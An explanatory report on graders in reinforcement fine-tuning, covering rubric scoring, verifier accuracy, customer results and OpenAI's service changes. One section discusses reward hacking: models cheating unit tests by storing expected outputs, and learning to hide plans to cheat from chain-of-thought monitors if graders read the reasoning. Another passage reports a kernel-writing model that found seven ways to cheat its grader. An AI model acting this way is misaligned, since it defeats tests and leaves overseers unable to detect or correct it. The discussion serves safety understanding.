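A rubric breaks one large judgement into smaller ones. The person who writes it decides what a good answer contains, and the grader model checks whether a particular answer contains it. A rubric helps less when its criteria take expertise to check. Checking whether an explanation "mentions stored data" takes little more than reading, while checking whether it "gives sound legal advice" takes almost as much expertise as judging it without a rubric.

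The simplest way to combine the criteria is to give each one a weight and calculate the share of the total weight that an answer earns:

*score = weights of the criteria met ÷ weights of all criteria*

The table below applies an invented rubric to three answers to the question "Does Copernicus encrypt data in transit?" The policy mentions encryption only for stored data.

| Criterion | Weight | "Copernicus encrypts stored data. Someone needs to check data in transit." | "Yes, Copernicus encrypts data in transit and at rest." | "I don't know." |
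|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that Copernicus encrypts stored data | 3 | Met | Met | Not met |
| States that someone needs to check data in transit | 4 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Makes no claim that the policy doesn't support | 2 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Has no more than two sentences | 1 | Met | Met | Met |
| **Score** | | **1.0** | **0.4** | **0.3** |

"I don't know" earns 0.3 because it is short and makes no unsupported claims. Criteria that reward the absence of a fault give points to empty answers. One remedy is to deduct points for the fault instead. If an answer loses 2 points for an unsupported claim and the other criteria add up to a maximum of 8, the three answers score 1, 0.25 and 0.125.

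The size of the deduction determines what the model learns about admitting ignorance. With a deduction of 3 points, "I don't know" scores the same as the answer with the false claim. With a larger deduction, "I don't know" scores higher, and when both answers appear in the same group, training favors admitting ignorance over making things up. Any deduction the developer chooses will influence this behavior, even if they don't consider it when choosing.

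A weighted average also lets small merits make up for a serious fault. In OpenAI's format, a developer can give each criterion its own `score_model` grader and combine the scores in a multigrader, whose formula can use the `min` function. With `min`, the answer receives the lowest of its criterion scores. This prevents a polite tone from making up for a false claim, but it removes most of the partial credit that helps a model get started on a hard task.

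Alternatively, the developer can put the whole rubric into one prompt and ask for a single overall score. This takes one call instead of four, and the grader model can account for problems the rubric's author didn't foresee, such as an answer that meets a criterion in one sentence and contradicts it in the next. But the grader model then sets the weight of each criterion, and the weights may vary from call to call. Separate verdicts also make it easier to find out why an answer lost points, which may be because the grader model misjudged it or because the criterion was badly chosen.

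In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested how capable a grader model has to be to apply a fixed list of criteria. They used short Python exercises, each with three unit tests that served as the criteria. The grader model read the code and the tests and predicted, without running anything, whether the code would pass each test. These predictions determined the answer's reward. They compare this to the rubric-based training in *Rubrics as Rewards* by Gunjal and colleagues (2025), where a judge grades individual criteria and the results are combined into one score. An advantage of using code is that running the tests shows whether each verdict was right.

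They trained Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 374 exercises and measured its progress on 90 others by running the tests. The score in the table is the average share of tests passed, minus a small penalty for badly formatted answers.

| Source of the reward in training | Best score on the 90 exercises |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.487 |
| Grader model with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 |
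| Grader model with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 |
| Running the tests | 0.900 |

Even with a precise rubric, a grader model can still have difficulty judging whether an answer meets it. The larger grader model produced about 93% of the improvement that running the tests did, and the smaller one produced about half, though both used the same very precise criteria. The smaller grader model still had to work out what the code would do, and it had half as many parameters as the model that wrote the code.

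Each grader model's result comes from a single training run, and the two models may have differed in more than accuracy, such as in which kinds of wrong code they accepted. Plesner and colleagues also caution that predicting test results may not produce the same pattern of errors as judging answers in other fields. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of grader model can matter a lot, but it can't show how large a grader for legal or medical answers should be.

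### Prompted graders, trained verifiers and reasoning

The graders described so far are general-purpose language models given instructions. Developers can instead train a model specifically to grade. They collect answers with known verdicts, often along with the question and the reference answer, and train the model to reproduce the verdicts. These verdicts record whether an answer is correct, unlike the rankings used to train a reward model.

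Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies they surveyed that specialized verifiers are more accurate than general language models but miss some valid variants of an answer. The accuracy gap seems to grow with difficulty. On hard items, general models lost about 20 points of accuracy, compared with 8 for the best systems. Some models trained to score answers are much too strict. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers were artificially corrupted, so they may have been easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

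Training a verifier doesn't necessarily make it hard to fool. Generative verifiers write out a verdict as text, while discriminative ones return only a number or a class. Huang and colleagues, whose results the survey includes, found that simple text patterns could fool generative verifiers with or without special training, while discriminative ones resisted them well. However, a discriminative verifier gives no reasons, so a developer who disagrees with a score has less information about how the verifier reached it.

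A prompt is also much easier to change than a trained verifier. If a grader model keeps rejecting answers in kilometers because the reference answer is in miles, one more line of instructions may fix it. A trained verifier may need new examples and another round of training. The verifier can also become outdated during a run, as the model being trained starts to write answers unlike those the verifier learned from. Gupta and Joshi mention a verifier for individual reasoning steps that lost accuracy this way when its developers didn't update it during training.

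A `score_model` grader can use any of nine general OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025, four of which are reasoning models (o1, o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini). Customers can't choose a trained verifier instead.

Reasoning models appear to be better graders. Plesner and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues that found them to be better verifiers than models that don't reason. Gupta and Joshi report a test in which each answer was only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. GPT-4o accepted 14.6% of these answers on average, and o1, a reasoning model, accepted 6.0%. The two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

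Reasoning plausibly helps on tasks where the grader model has to work something out. For example, checking whether 0.028672 equals 448/15625 takes long division, and a model that has to give its verdict immediately can only guess. A cheaper model is probably good enough for deciding whether "Paris" matches "Paris, France", which takes no such work.

Reasoning costs money, which is a reason not to use it everywhere. If a grader used 1,000 tokens of thinking per answer, the roughly 10,000 answers in the OpenAI job described earlier would require 10 million tokens. OpenAI lets developers choose among four levels of reasoning effort, from minimal to high, so they can test whether extra thinking changes the scores before they pay for it.

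### Does the grader read the reasoning?

A reasoning model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. OpenAI lists no template field that would pass this text to a grader, so a developer's grader scores only the final answer. If the developer asks the model to include an explanation in its answer, the grader can score that too, but the explanation may not match the reasoning the model used.

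Reading the chain of thought would let a grader detect lucky guesses and right answers that rest on bad arguments. Some researchers therefore use process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning, but these don't reliably reward good logic. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained against such a grader lost 43% of its reward gain when the researchers rephrased its responses, so much of the gain came from wording.

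Reading the reasoning would also take a lot of compute. In the same OpenAI job, the grader model would have had to process about 1.65 million more tokens in each training step.

Another reason to keep the chain of thought away from graders is that AI companies use it to detect misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so that someone can block or review the response. This works because the reasoning may reveal things that training discourages the model from showing in its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat, which makes it easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

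Training can remove this kind of evidence if the reward depends on the chain of thought. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming task. One solves it honestly, one fails, and two cheat by storing the outputs that the tests expect. The plan to cheat appears in the reasoning of only one of the cheating attempts, and the grader can't recognize the cheating from the code alone. The table shows the rewards and GRPO advantages when the grader reads only the code, and when it also reads the reasoning and gives 0 to any attempt whose reasoning reveals the cheating.

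| Attempt | Code only: reward | Advantage | Code and reasoning: reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheats and says so in the reasoning | 1 | 0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| Cheats without saying so | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| Fails | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1 |

A grader that reads the reasoning can penalize one of the two cheats, but this also raises the advantage of the silent one from 0.58 to 1. The model might learn to stop cheating, since attempts that plan to cheat usually do. It might also learn to stop mentioning its cheating, and then a human or a monitor reading the reasoning would no longer find out. When the grader reads only the code, training encourages both cheats, but the admission remains in the record, so the developers have a chance to notice the problem and fix the grader.

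OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies this argument to the company's most advanced models. It sets out early guidelines for the safety documentation that OpenAI thinks developers should have before they continue any large reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. OpenAI expects the guidelines to change as it learns more.

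Training still affects the chain of thought when the grader can't see it. GRPO gives the whole response one advantage, so a high score for the final answer also makes the reasoning before it more likely. But a consistent grader gives identical answers the same reward whatever reasoning came before them, so training doesn't directly reward reasoning for looking innocent. It may still encourage innocent-looking reasoning indirectly, because a model that learns to keep incriminating statements out of its answers could start leaving them out of its reasoning too.

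Even companies that try to follow this rule have broken it by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had scored chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group, mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

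Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a similar problem. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company reported that it had accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos. The same technical error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

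OpenAI's finding suggests that limited grading of a model's reasoning may do little measurable damage. It doesn't show that deliberate and sustained grading would be safe, and OpenAI says it has previously shown that rewarding well-behaved reasoning can lead a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. OpenAI found its own accidental cases with a new automated system that looks for graded chains of thought. Developers who run their own training with open tools have to check for this themselves, because their code separates the reasoning from the answer, and a mistake there can send both to the grader.

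## What have graders been used for, and with what results?

When OpenAI opened RFT to outside developers in May 2025, it published results from companies that had tried the service early. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* divides the work into three groups: writing code that must pass automatic checks, pulling facts out of messy text into a fixed format, and making decisions under complicated rules. The table shows six of the figures VentureBeat reported at the launch. F1, a measure of accuracy, is explained below.

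| Company | Task | Reported gain | Baseline in the launch report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runloop | Write code that uses Stripe's payment software | 12% | Not given |
| Milo | Handle complex scheduling | 25 points in correctness | Not given |
| Harvey | Extract citations from legal documents | 20% in F1 | Not given |
| Ambience | Assign diagnosis codes | 12 points | Doctors |
| Accordance | Analyze tax problems | 39% in accuracy | Not given |
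| SafetyKit | Apply content moderation policies | 4 points in F1 | An earlier F1 of 86% |

OpenAI and its customers supplied these figures, and OpenAI chose which customers to feature. Some of the figures are also ambiguous. If Accordance's model started at 50% accuracy, a 39% improvement could have raised it to either 69.5% or 89%, depending on whether the improvement is relative or in percentage points.

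None of the six includes a comparison with the same model given a better prompt. This is a serious gap, because a better prompt is much cheaper than training and can help a lot. In the recreation of the gene demonstration, adding one instruction produced about half the gain that RFT did.

### Generated code

Runloop, which sells isolated environments for running AI-written code, has described its Stripe task in some detail, though for a different model and training service. In *Training an Expert Coding Agent with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Sandler, Favero and Tejankar (2025) report on training Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model whose weights anyone can download, on Predibase's training platform. The prompts were questions a software engineer might ask about Stripe, such as how to combine coupons with usage-based billing.

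One grader checked the format of the response, including file names and labelled blocks of code. The other looked for particular Stripe calls and checked their parameters against Stripe's guides. It used AST-grep, which searches code by its structure instead of its exact text, so differences in spacing didn't lower the score.

After Runloop trained the model on ten prompts, its score on the AST-grep check rose from 33% to 71%, more than twice o4-mini's score without training. Runloop also tried putting Stripe's documentation into the prompts for o3-mini and o4-mini, but the models still invented functions and followed outdated instructions. This is some evidence that prompting alone wasn't enough, though neither was the model Runloop trained.

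Sandler and colleagues acknowledge that the AST-grep check doesn't prove that code is correct. It never runs the program, so code with all the right calls could still fail. They tried adding stricter checks for programming errors and mismatched data types, but training became unstable, even when they added these checks only after the model had learned to pass the easier ones. They suspect that the model passed the stricter checks too rarely to learn from them.

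In *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, Andrew Jesson of TensorZero, which makes software for building language-model applications, tested OpenAI's service. Jesson compared o4-mini without fine-tuning, o4-mini after RFT, and GPT-4.1 mini after supervised fine-tuning. One task was to solve programming problems by typing commands into a terminal. RFT significantly improved performance on this task with training data from only two conversations, which contained 17 model responses. Supervised fine-tuning worsened performance, even with more data.

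The RFT run cost $168.57, including $36.90 for the grader, against $0.70 for supervised fine-tuning on the same data. Jesson used a different model for each method, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. It does show what a customer choosing between the two products might have got for the money.

### Facts in a fixed format

Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, measured its model's citations with F1. This score combines precision, the share of the extracted items that are right, with recall, the share of the right items that the model extracts:

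*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Suppose four passages in a contract support a claim, and the model extracts five passages, three of them correct. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67. If it extracted all 100 passages in the contract, its recall would be 1 but its F1 would be only 0.08. F1 is a sensible basis for a grader because the model can't score well by copying everything.

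Harvey's fine-tuned model matched GPT-4o's accuracy and ran faster. GPT-4o reached that accuracy without special training, so the main benefit for Harvey may have been speed.

Ambience Healthcare's task was to choose codes from ICD-10, a standard list of diagnoses that American clinics use for billing. The company assembled a test set of complex cases from several medical specialties, and at least four expert clinicians agreed on the right codes for each case. It then recruited 18 board-certified doctors to code cases too, NBC Miami reported. Ambience said its model beat the doctors by 27%. If this is the same comparison as the 12 points in the table, the doctors scored about 44 and the model about 56.

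The comparison may help a clinic decide whether to use the product, but it doesn't show what RFT contributed, because the model might have beaten the doctors without it.

A later figure from Ambience was smaller. In *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, a December 2025 talk, Zi and Hang of OpenAI reported a gain of five points in F1 and an 18% reduction in response time for a version that could use tools. Zi said the gain might look small because many cases are ambiguous and even experts disagree about them.

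In Jesson's extraction test, the model had to list the people, organizations, locations and other names in a text. RFT with ten examples cost $65.07 and improved on the untrained o4-mini. Supervised fine-tuning on all 127 examples cost $0.41, gave better results, and produced a model that was 11 times cheaper to run.

The grader in that test was a language model with a rubric, although a program could have scored the answers. The rubric gave 0.75 to an answer with one or two names missing. One of the texts, a line of sports results, contained only two names, so an answer that missed one of them could still earn 0.75, whereas its F1 score would have been 0.67. Using a program to calculate F1 would also have saved the $15.07 that Jesson spent on grading.

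### Decisions under complex rules

SafetyKit used RFT to train a model that decides whether content breaks a moderation policy. F1 rose from 86% to 90% in production. If precision and recall were equal, the number of violations missed would have fallen from 14 in every 100 to 10. These scores reflect real use, but the content could have changed between the two measurements.

OpenAI published the graders for some of its featured tasks, including Stripe code, legal excerpts and tax analysis, but not for moderation, medical codes or scheduling. The grader matters a great deal in moderation because violations are usually rare, so a model can score well on a simple label check by approving everything. OpenAI recommends balancing the dataset or giving rare cases more weight.

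Accordance reported that its tax model beat all the leading models on tax reasoning benchmarks. That is a stronger claim than saying the model improved on its own starting point, but it doesn't show how the other models would have done with Accordance's best prompt.

In Jesson's third test, RFT made o4-mini perform worse than it had before training, and supervised fine-tuning did better than RFT. The task came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a model acts as a customer service agent for a shop. The customer stories that OpenAI featured include no such failures, though other companies may well have had them.

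### Grading an agent's whole run

An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a company's customer database, and reading what they return. In OpenAI's original RFT service, the model couldn't call a customer's tools during training. OpenAI's later Agent RFT service allowed this and let a grader score the whole run.

The platform gives each run an identifier and attaches it to every tool call and to the final answer, so the customer's server can keep a record of what the agent did. When the run ends, an endpoint grader, which is a program on the customer's server, can use that record to score the run. The score can therefore depend on how the agent reached its answer. For example, the grader can deduct points for unnecessary searches.

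Since GRPO doesn't distinguish between the parts of a run, it makes the pointless searches in a successful run more likely along with the useful ones. Deducting points for tool calls can correct this. Suppose four runs reach the right answer, using 3, 4, 8 and 9 calls. If the grader scores only the answer, all four get 1 and the model learns nothing from them. If it deducts 0.01 per call, the scores are 0.97, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.91, and the advantages are about 1.18, 0.78, −0.78 and −1.18, so training favors the runs with fewer calls.

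Customers can also limit tool calls, stopping any run that exceeds the limit and penalizing the model. Hang said models learn to stay within such a limit while keeping or improving their accuracy.

Zi demonstrated the method on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The model had to find the right report among about 2,800 documents with at most ten tool calls. The answers were numbers, but the team used a grader model because comparing the numbers directly scored some answers wrongly when they differed in formatting or units. Over about 50 training steps, the average score on the validation questions rose from 0.53 to 0.65, and the model used fewer reasoning tokens and tool calls. The scores came from the grader model, so errors in its grading could distort the measured gain.

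Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, trained a model to choose which files to edit in response to a user's request. The reward was the F1 score between the model's choices and the files the user had edited. Training on about 100 examples improved the result by 5 points, and training on about 1,000 improved it by 10. The model also learned to make several tool calls at once, which cut the number of turns from 8–10 to about 4.

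According to InfoQ's *OpenAI at QCon AI NYC*, Hang advised customers that continuous rewards work better than all-or-nothing ones. Cosine, another maker of coding agents, partly did the opposite by giving 0 to any code that failed the tests. The model could earn extra points for style or for checking its own work only if its code passed. This kept it from earning points for attractive code that didn't work. But so many attempts failed that Cosine had to use larger batches, and more computing power, to get some successes in each batch. Zi said the trained model beat the best existing models on several coding benchmarks, but gave no scores.

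Mako trained GPT-5 to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and Zi said it beat the state of the art by about 72%. The team got this result after finding and blocking seven ways the model was cheating the grader. The system generated three kernels for each task and kept the best, so part of the lead may come from the extra attempts.

Hang recommended tasks in which success doesn't depend on taste. Genspark's agent, however, makes presentations, where appearance matters. Zi reported an 88% improvement on the agent's worst cases, but that number is hard to judge without knowing how Genspark scored the slides.

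Training with real tools isn't always safe, since an agent learning to issue refunds might issue thousands. Hang said some customers use imitation tools instead. An agent can learn from these to write well-formed tool calls, but they are much less useful for learning to reason about the results, because that requires realistic information.

### What OpenAI's service allowed in 2025

The service that opened in May 2025 could train only o4-mini, and the model had to complete its task in a single response, with no conversation or outside tools. Customers first had to verify their organization's identity. They paid $100 an hour for training, plus a separate charge for the tokens that a grader model used. Agent RFT came later and reached few customers.

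OpenAI required graders to score answers during a run without a person involved. Grader models had to come from OpenAI's list, which excluded customers' fine-tuned models. VentureBeat reported that companies could use outside grader models, including open-source ones, but this conflicts with OpenAI's list. Python graders had no network access, so they couldn't bypass the list by calling another company's model.

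According to OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit*, RFT for GPT-5 was in a private beta with dozens of customers by October 2025. OpenAI added custom tool calls and custom graders to that beta. Customers outside the beta could still use RFT only with o4-mini.

### Who can use the method now?

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. On 2 July, it also excluded organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

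For RFT, the practical deadline is earlier. OpenAI's guide lists only o4-mini for RFT, and that model is due to shut down on 23 October 2026, along with the models customers have fine-tuned from it. As of 7 October, eligible customers should still be able to run RFT jobs, but they would have only about two weeks to use the results. The original August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December. Unless OpenAI adds another model, customers will not be able to use the last weeks before the January deadline for RFT.

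OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its deprecation notice, or in the part of its email that a customer quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum. The customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. A participant in another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, suspected a shortage of computing power. Tessl, which sells tools for AI coding agents, argued that stronger general models have reduced the need for fine-tuning. These are all outside opinions, and all three could be true.

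The closest replacement is Microsoft's Foundry service, whose documentation lists RFT as generally available for o4-mini and by invitation for GPT-5. Its graders work almost as they do at OpenAI, but only GPT-4o and o3-mini can act as grader models, and endpoint graders are still in private preview. The service pauses a job when training and grading have cost $5,000, and the customer can then use the latest version of the model or pay to continue. In April 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI began its shutdown, Microsoft (2026) made o4-mini training available in more regions. OpenAI's shutdown dates apply to its own service, so customers need to check Microsoft's dates separately.

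*Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs*, an Amazon walkthrough republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub, shows how to train gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on school mathematics problems. The developer uploads questions and reference answers, and supplies the grader as a Lambda function, a short program that Amazon runs on demand. Bedrock then trains the model with GRPO. Developers can use much of their existing code because Bedrock accepts requests in OpenAI's format.

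With open-source libraries such as TRL and verl, developers can run the whole process themselves. They can choose any open-weight model, write any grader and keep the trained model for as long as they like, but they have to provide the hardware and fix whatever breaks.

Harvey, one of the early customers of OpenAI's service, has since trained open-weight models with other companies. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent with Applied Compute* describes a grader model, GPT-5 Mini, that checks an agent's legal work against a rubric. Checking each criterion in a separate call was expensive, so for its final evaluations Harvey had the grader check four at a time. ZenML's *Post-Training a Frontier Legal AI Agent Through Full-Stack Optimization* reports that after training, GLM-5.1 met 91.3% of the criteria, up from 85.3%. It met every criterion on 12.6% of tasks, up from 5.9%, but still missed at least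 one on about seven tasks out of eight.

Harvey also worked with Fireworks AI to train another open-weight model, Kimi K3. Fireworks AI's *Post-Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long-Horizon Legal Work* reports that the model's score rose from 58.8% to 74.0% on an outside test of corporate legal work and from 49.3% to 55.5% on a contract-editing test. The companies reported these gains themselves, but they are better evidence of improvement than a rising score from the training grader. Neither test was part of the training, so the model had no chance to learn what they reward.

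## Why did practitioners find graders confusing?

For five months after OpenAI announced RFT, most people who wanted to use it had no guide and couldn't try the graders. In a Q&A on its developer forum that December, OpenAI's API team said it was still working on a guide. It admitted that applicants would find it hard to tell whether a task was suitable, because they couldn't yet see which graders the service offered. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the announcement left more technical questions than answers, and that people who build AI products knew very little about how reinforcement learning changes a model. He thought good practice was far from settled even for ordinary fine-tuning.

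The evidence of what people misunderstood is anecdotal, drawn from forum questions, comments under news stories and a few blog posts, some by people who had never used the service. It shows that particular misreadings occurred but not how common they were, since people who understood graders had little reason to post. Some users coped well. Greenblatt (2025) tried the service about a month after its launch and, in *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, called the documentation "pretty reasonable", though he would have liked a complete worked example and published one himself.

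### What kind of training is this?

On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, the thread about OpenAI's announcement opened with a user, brandonb, asking what advantages reinforcement learning had over direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. brandonb also mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences supplies the scores. Another user replied that RFT was different from both. A third wrote, "Is it? We have no idea."

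The two soon came close to agreeing that OpenAI might well be using the same algorithm as in RLHF, but with the reward coming from a grader rather than from people's preferences. The sceptic had a point about the algorithm, which OpenAI still hasn't published in detail.

Anyone who came to RFT from RLHF could reasonably expect to need a reward model and a dataset to train it on. In June 2025, Nutas (2025) asked on Microsoft's forum how to design a grader, in *How to do correct RFT data, grader and response format*. The accepted reply gave the same impression, with a section on how to train a grader. It suggested labelling 100 to 500 responses of varying quality with scores such as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. That is a sensible way to collect data for a reward model, but Microsoft's service had no step for training a grader. Customers wrote a prompt for an existing model or chose another type of grader.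 They could still have used the labelled responses to test the prompt.

Another commenter in brandonb's thread dismissed RFT as "traditional supervised reinforcement learning" and suspected that OpenAI avoided the word "supervised" to make the method seem new. This is half right, because the examples in the demonstration did include correct answers. But gwern, a well-known writer on AI, pointed out in the thread that users supply a question and an answer without the working in between.

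In a later discussion of a different training tool, kcorbitt, one of the tool's developers, explained more clearly how reinforcement learning differs from fine-tuning. The example was a model writing code to find how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Supervised fine-tuning would need a line of code that counts the letters, while reinforcement learning would need only the number 3, because any code that printed 3 would earn the reward.

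The abbreviation "RFT" is also confusing because in research papers it can stand for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model answers each question several times, a checker discards the wrong answers, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy the rest. OpenAI's guide adds to the confusion by describing its own method as "sampling many answers and choosing the best ones", which fits rejection sampling better than the policy-gradient updates the guide mentions elsewhere. Suppose four answers in the gene task score 1, 0.7, 0 and 0. Rejection sampling might keep only the first. GRPO makes the first two more likely, the second by a smaller amount, and makes the two failures less likely.

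### Where does the correct answer go?

OpenAI's guide introduces RFT by contrasting it with training on fixed "correct" answers. But OpenAI's reference page for graders begins by describing them as a way to compare a model's output with "reference answers", meaning stored correct answers. The two descriptions are compatible, because the grader may use the stored answer even though the model doesn't learn to copy it. A developer who read only the guide's introduction could easily conclude that the dataset needn't contain correct answers.

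When the service opened, The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* repeated the contrast, describing RFT as using a programmable grader "instead of relying on fixed answers". But the gene demonstration, the best-known example of RFT at the time, relied on one fixed answer per patient.

Whether a dataset needs reference answers depends on the grader. OpenAI's Bigio described them as optional in a 2025 workshop, *RFT, DPO, SFT*. A program that checks whether an equation adds up to 100 doesn't need a stored solution, but a string check needs one to compare the answer with.

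Nutas tried to train a model to write philosophical essays as "Dr. Andrei Nutas", using about 9 million tokens of data, but the training jobs kept failing. Both sample rows in Nutas's post ended with a complete essay as the assistant's message. Supervised fine-tuning uses that format, but RFT requires the last message to come from the user so that the model being trained can write the reply.

The accepted reply, from a Microsoft moderator, approved the format. Two days later, another user suggested that the jobs were failing because the data didn't include the correct answer. This was closer to the problem, but the data did include the essays, in the wrong place. Moving each essay from the messages to a separate field would have corrected the format and given the grader a reference. There may have been other faults, but Nutas didn't post the error messages.

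Microsoft's instructions at the time were contradictory. *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)* first lists a requirement that the final message be a reference answer, but a later list requires the final message to come from the user. The sample row follows the second rule and stores the puzzle's answer outside the messages, in a field called `final_answer`.

Someone who tried to follow both lists might put the reference answer in a user message, where the model being trained would see it. The model could then score well by copying the answer, without getting better at handling questions from real users, who don't supply one. Microsoft's later page omits the first rule and puts the answer in an extra field for the grader.

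### What counts as a grader?

Readers of the launch coverage could also conclude that every grader is a language model. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* said that RFT "uses a grader model" to score several responses to each prompt. A few lines later, it said developers could define a grading function or use one of OpenAI's models. Lambert's analysis in Interconnects puts "grader models" and "configs" together in a heading, although the text beneath it makes clear that code can do the grading.

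OpenAI's vocabulary added to the confusion. In explaining model graders, OpenAI says the "grader model" evaluates the "training model". Here "training model" means the model being trained, but it could equally mean a model that trains another one.

The word "grader" can even refer to a person. OpenAI's guide says RFT requires "expert graders" to agree on the ideal output, which a developer might take to mean hiring experts to score answers during training. But in its advice on use cases, OpenAI says a grader must produce a score without human involvement. Experts are needed earlier, to test whether the task is clear enough. The forum reply from OpenAI's API team was clearer because it referred to "expert humans" who should arrive at the same answer.

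People can also easily credit a grader with knowledge it doesn't have. OpenAI's guide refers to "your grader's understanding of quality", and one of its example prompts tells the model it is an expert grader. But a string check has no such understanding, and calling a model an expert doesn't give it new facts.

Nutas wanted the grader to judge how factual the essays were and how closely they matched the author's voice. A capable grader model could probably catch a false statement about Kant or Nietzsche, whose work appears often in its training data. It would have much more trouble judging whether an essay represents Nutas's own views, unless the prompt included a reference essay or a summary of those views.

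### Which reasoning does the grader score?

On OpenAI's service, the grader scores only the final answer, but a quick reader could conclude from two accurate descriptions by OpenAI that it scores the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates*, a forum post from the launch, describes RFT as a technique that uses "chain-of-thought reasoning and task-specific grading". OpenAI's guide says that training reinforces the chain of thought behind higher-scored responses.

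People also use "reasoning" for two different texts, the explanation in a model's answer and the hidden chain of thought. In the gene demonstration, the model's answer included a short explanation of why it had chosen those genes. When OpenAI's presenters showed this explanation on screen during the broadcast, Reese called it useful to see "the model's reasoning".

Microsoft made the distinction harder to see in April 2026. It suggested combining a string check for the correct answer with a grader model for "reasoning quality", without saying which text the grader model should read. In the format that Microsoft documents, the obvious text to grade is an explanation that the developer has asked the model to include in its answer. A high score would then show that the explanation was persuasive, which is useful if customers are going to read it, but not that the model had reached its answer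 that way.

Some people understood this from the beginning. On the day of the announcement, one user in brandonb's thread explained that RFT optimizes the hidden chain of thought to reach a correct answer, "as judged by a predefined grader". In August 2025, a commenter in a discussion of *Dispelling misconceptions about RLHF* (2025) made the related point that a reasoning model's reward depends on its final answer and not on how closely it follows a complete reference transcript.

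### Rising scores and small datasets

During the broadcast, OpenAI's presenters showed a graph of the average validation score rising, and Allard said this meant the model had "really learned to generalize". That was a fair conclusion in the gene task, because the validation cases had different correct genes from the training cases and the grader only had to find a gene's position in a list.

The same graph would mean less with an unreliable grader. Validation uses new questions but the same grader, so it can reveal that a model has memorized the training questions but not that the grader is rewarding the wrong thing. If a grader model gives long explanations higher scores, a model that learns to write longer ones will score better on both training and validation questions. Microsoft warned in its preview guide that the average reward might not reflect performance if the grader was inappropriate,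 and advised customers to read some of the model's outputs.

Small validation sets are another problem. In the job log that OpenAI reproduces, the average reward at step 10 is 0.42 on the training questions and 0.68 on the validation questions. Dividing the total validation tokens by the average per answer shows that the validation score came from only 20 answers. If each answer scored either 0 or 1, the standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves an average, would be about 0.1. A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 between two validation checks could easily be luck.

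The gap between 0.42 and 0.68 doesn't show that the model did better on unfamiliar questions, since the validation questions may have been easier. Comparing one training step with the next has the same problem, because each step can use different questions. OpenAI's platform also keeps the three versions of the model with the highest validation scores. That rule is reasonable, but with so few answers the top version may have scored highest by luck, and it would then score lower on a fresh test.

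The idea that a dozen examples are enough comes from OpenAI's video. One presenter spoke of a few dozen examples, and a colleague replied that it was crazy to do that with "just 12", according to an automatic transcript. Lambert speculated in Interconnects that ten examples might be enough if a subject was very new to the model. His own team's experiments used a few thousand questions and hundreds of thousands of sampled answers.

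Official advice varied as well. OpenAI suggested starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples to see whether RFT was useful at all. Microsoft's preview guide gave the same range in one place, but in another it recommended a few hundred, rising to about 1,000. In September 2025, *o4-mini Reinforcement Fine-tuning (RFT) Now Generally Available on Azure AI Foundry* (Muralidharan, 2025) put the starting point for Microsoft's customers at 100 examples. Bigio told his workshop that supervised fine-tuning begins to show results at 50 to 100 examples and that RFT can use fewer.

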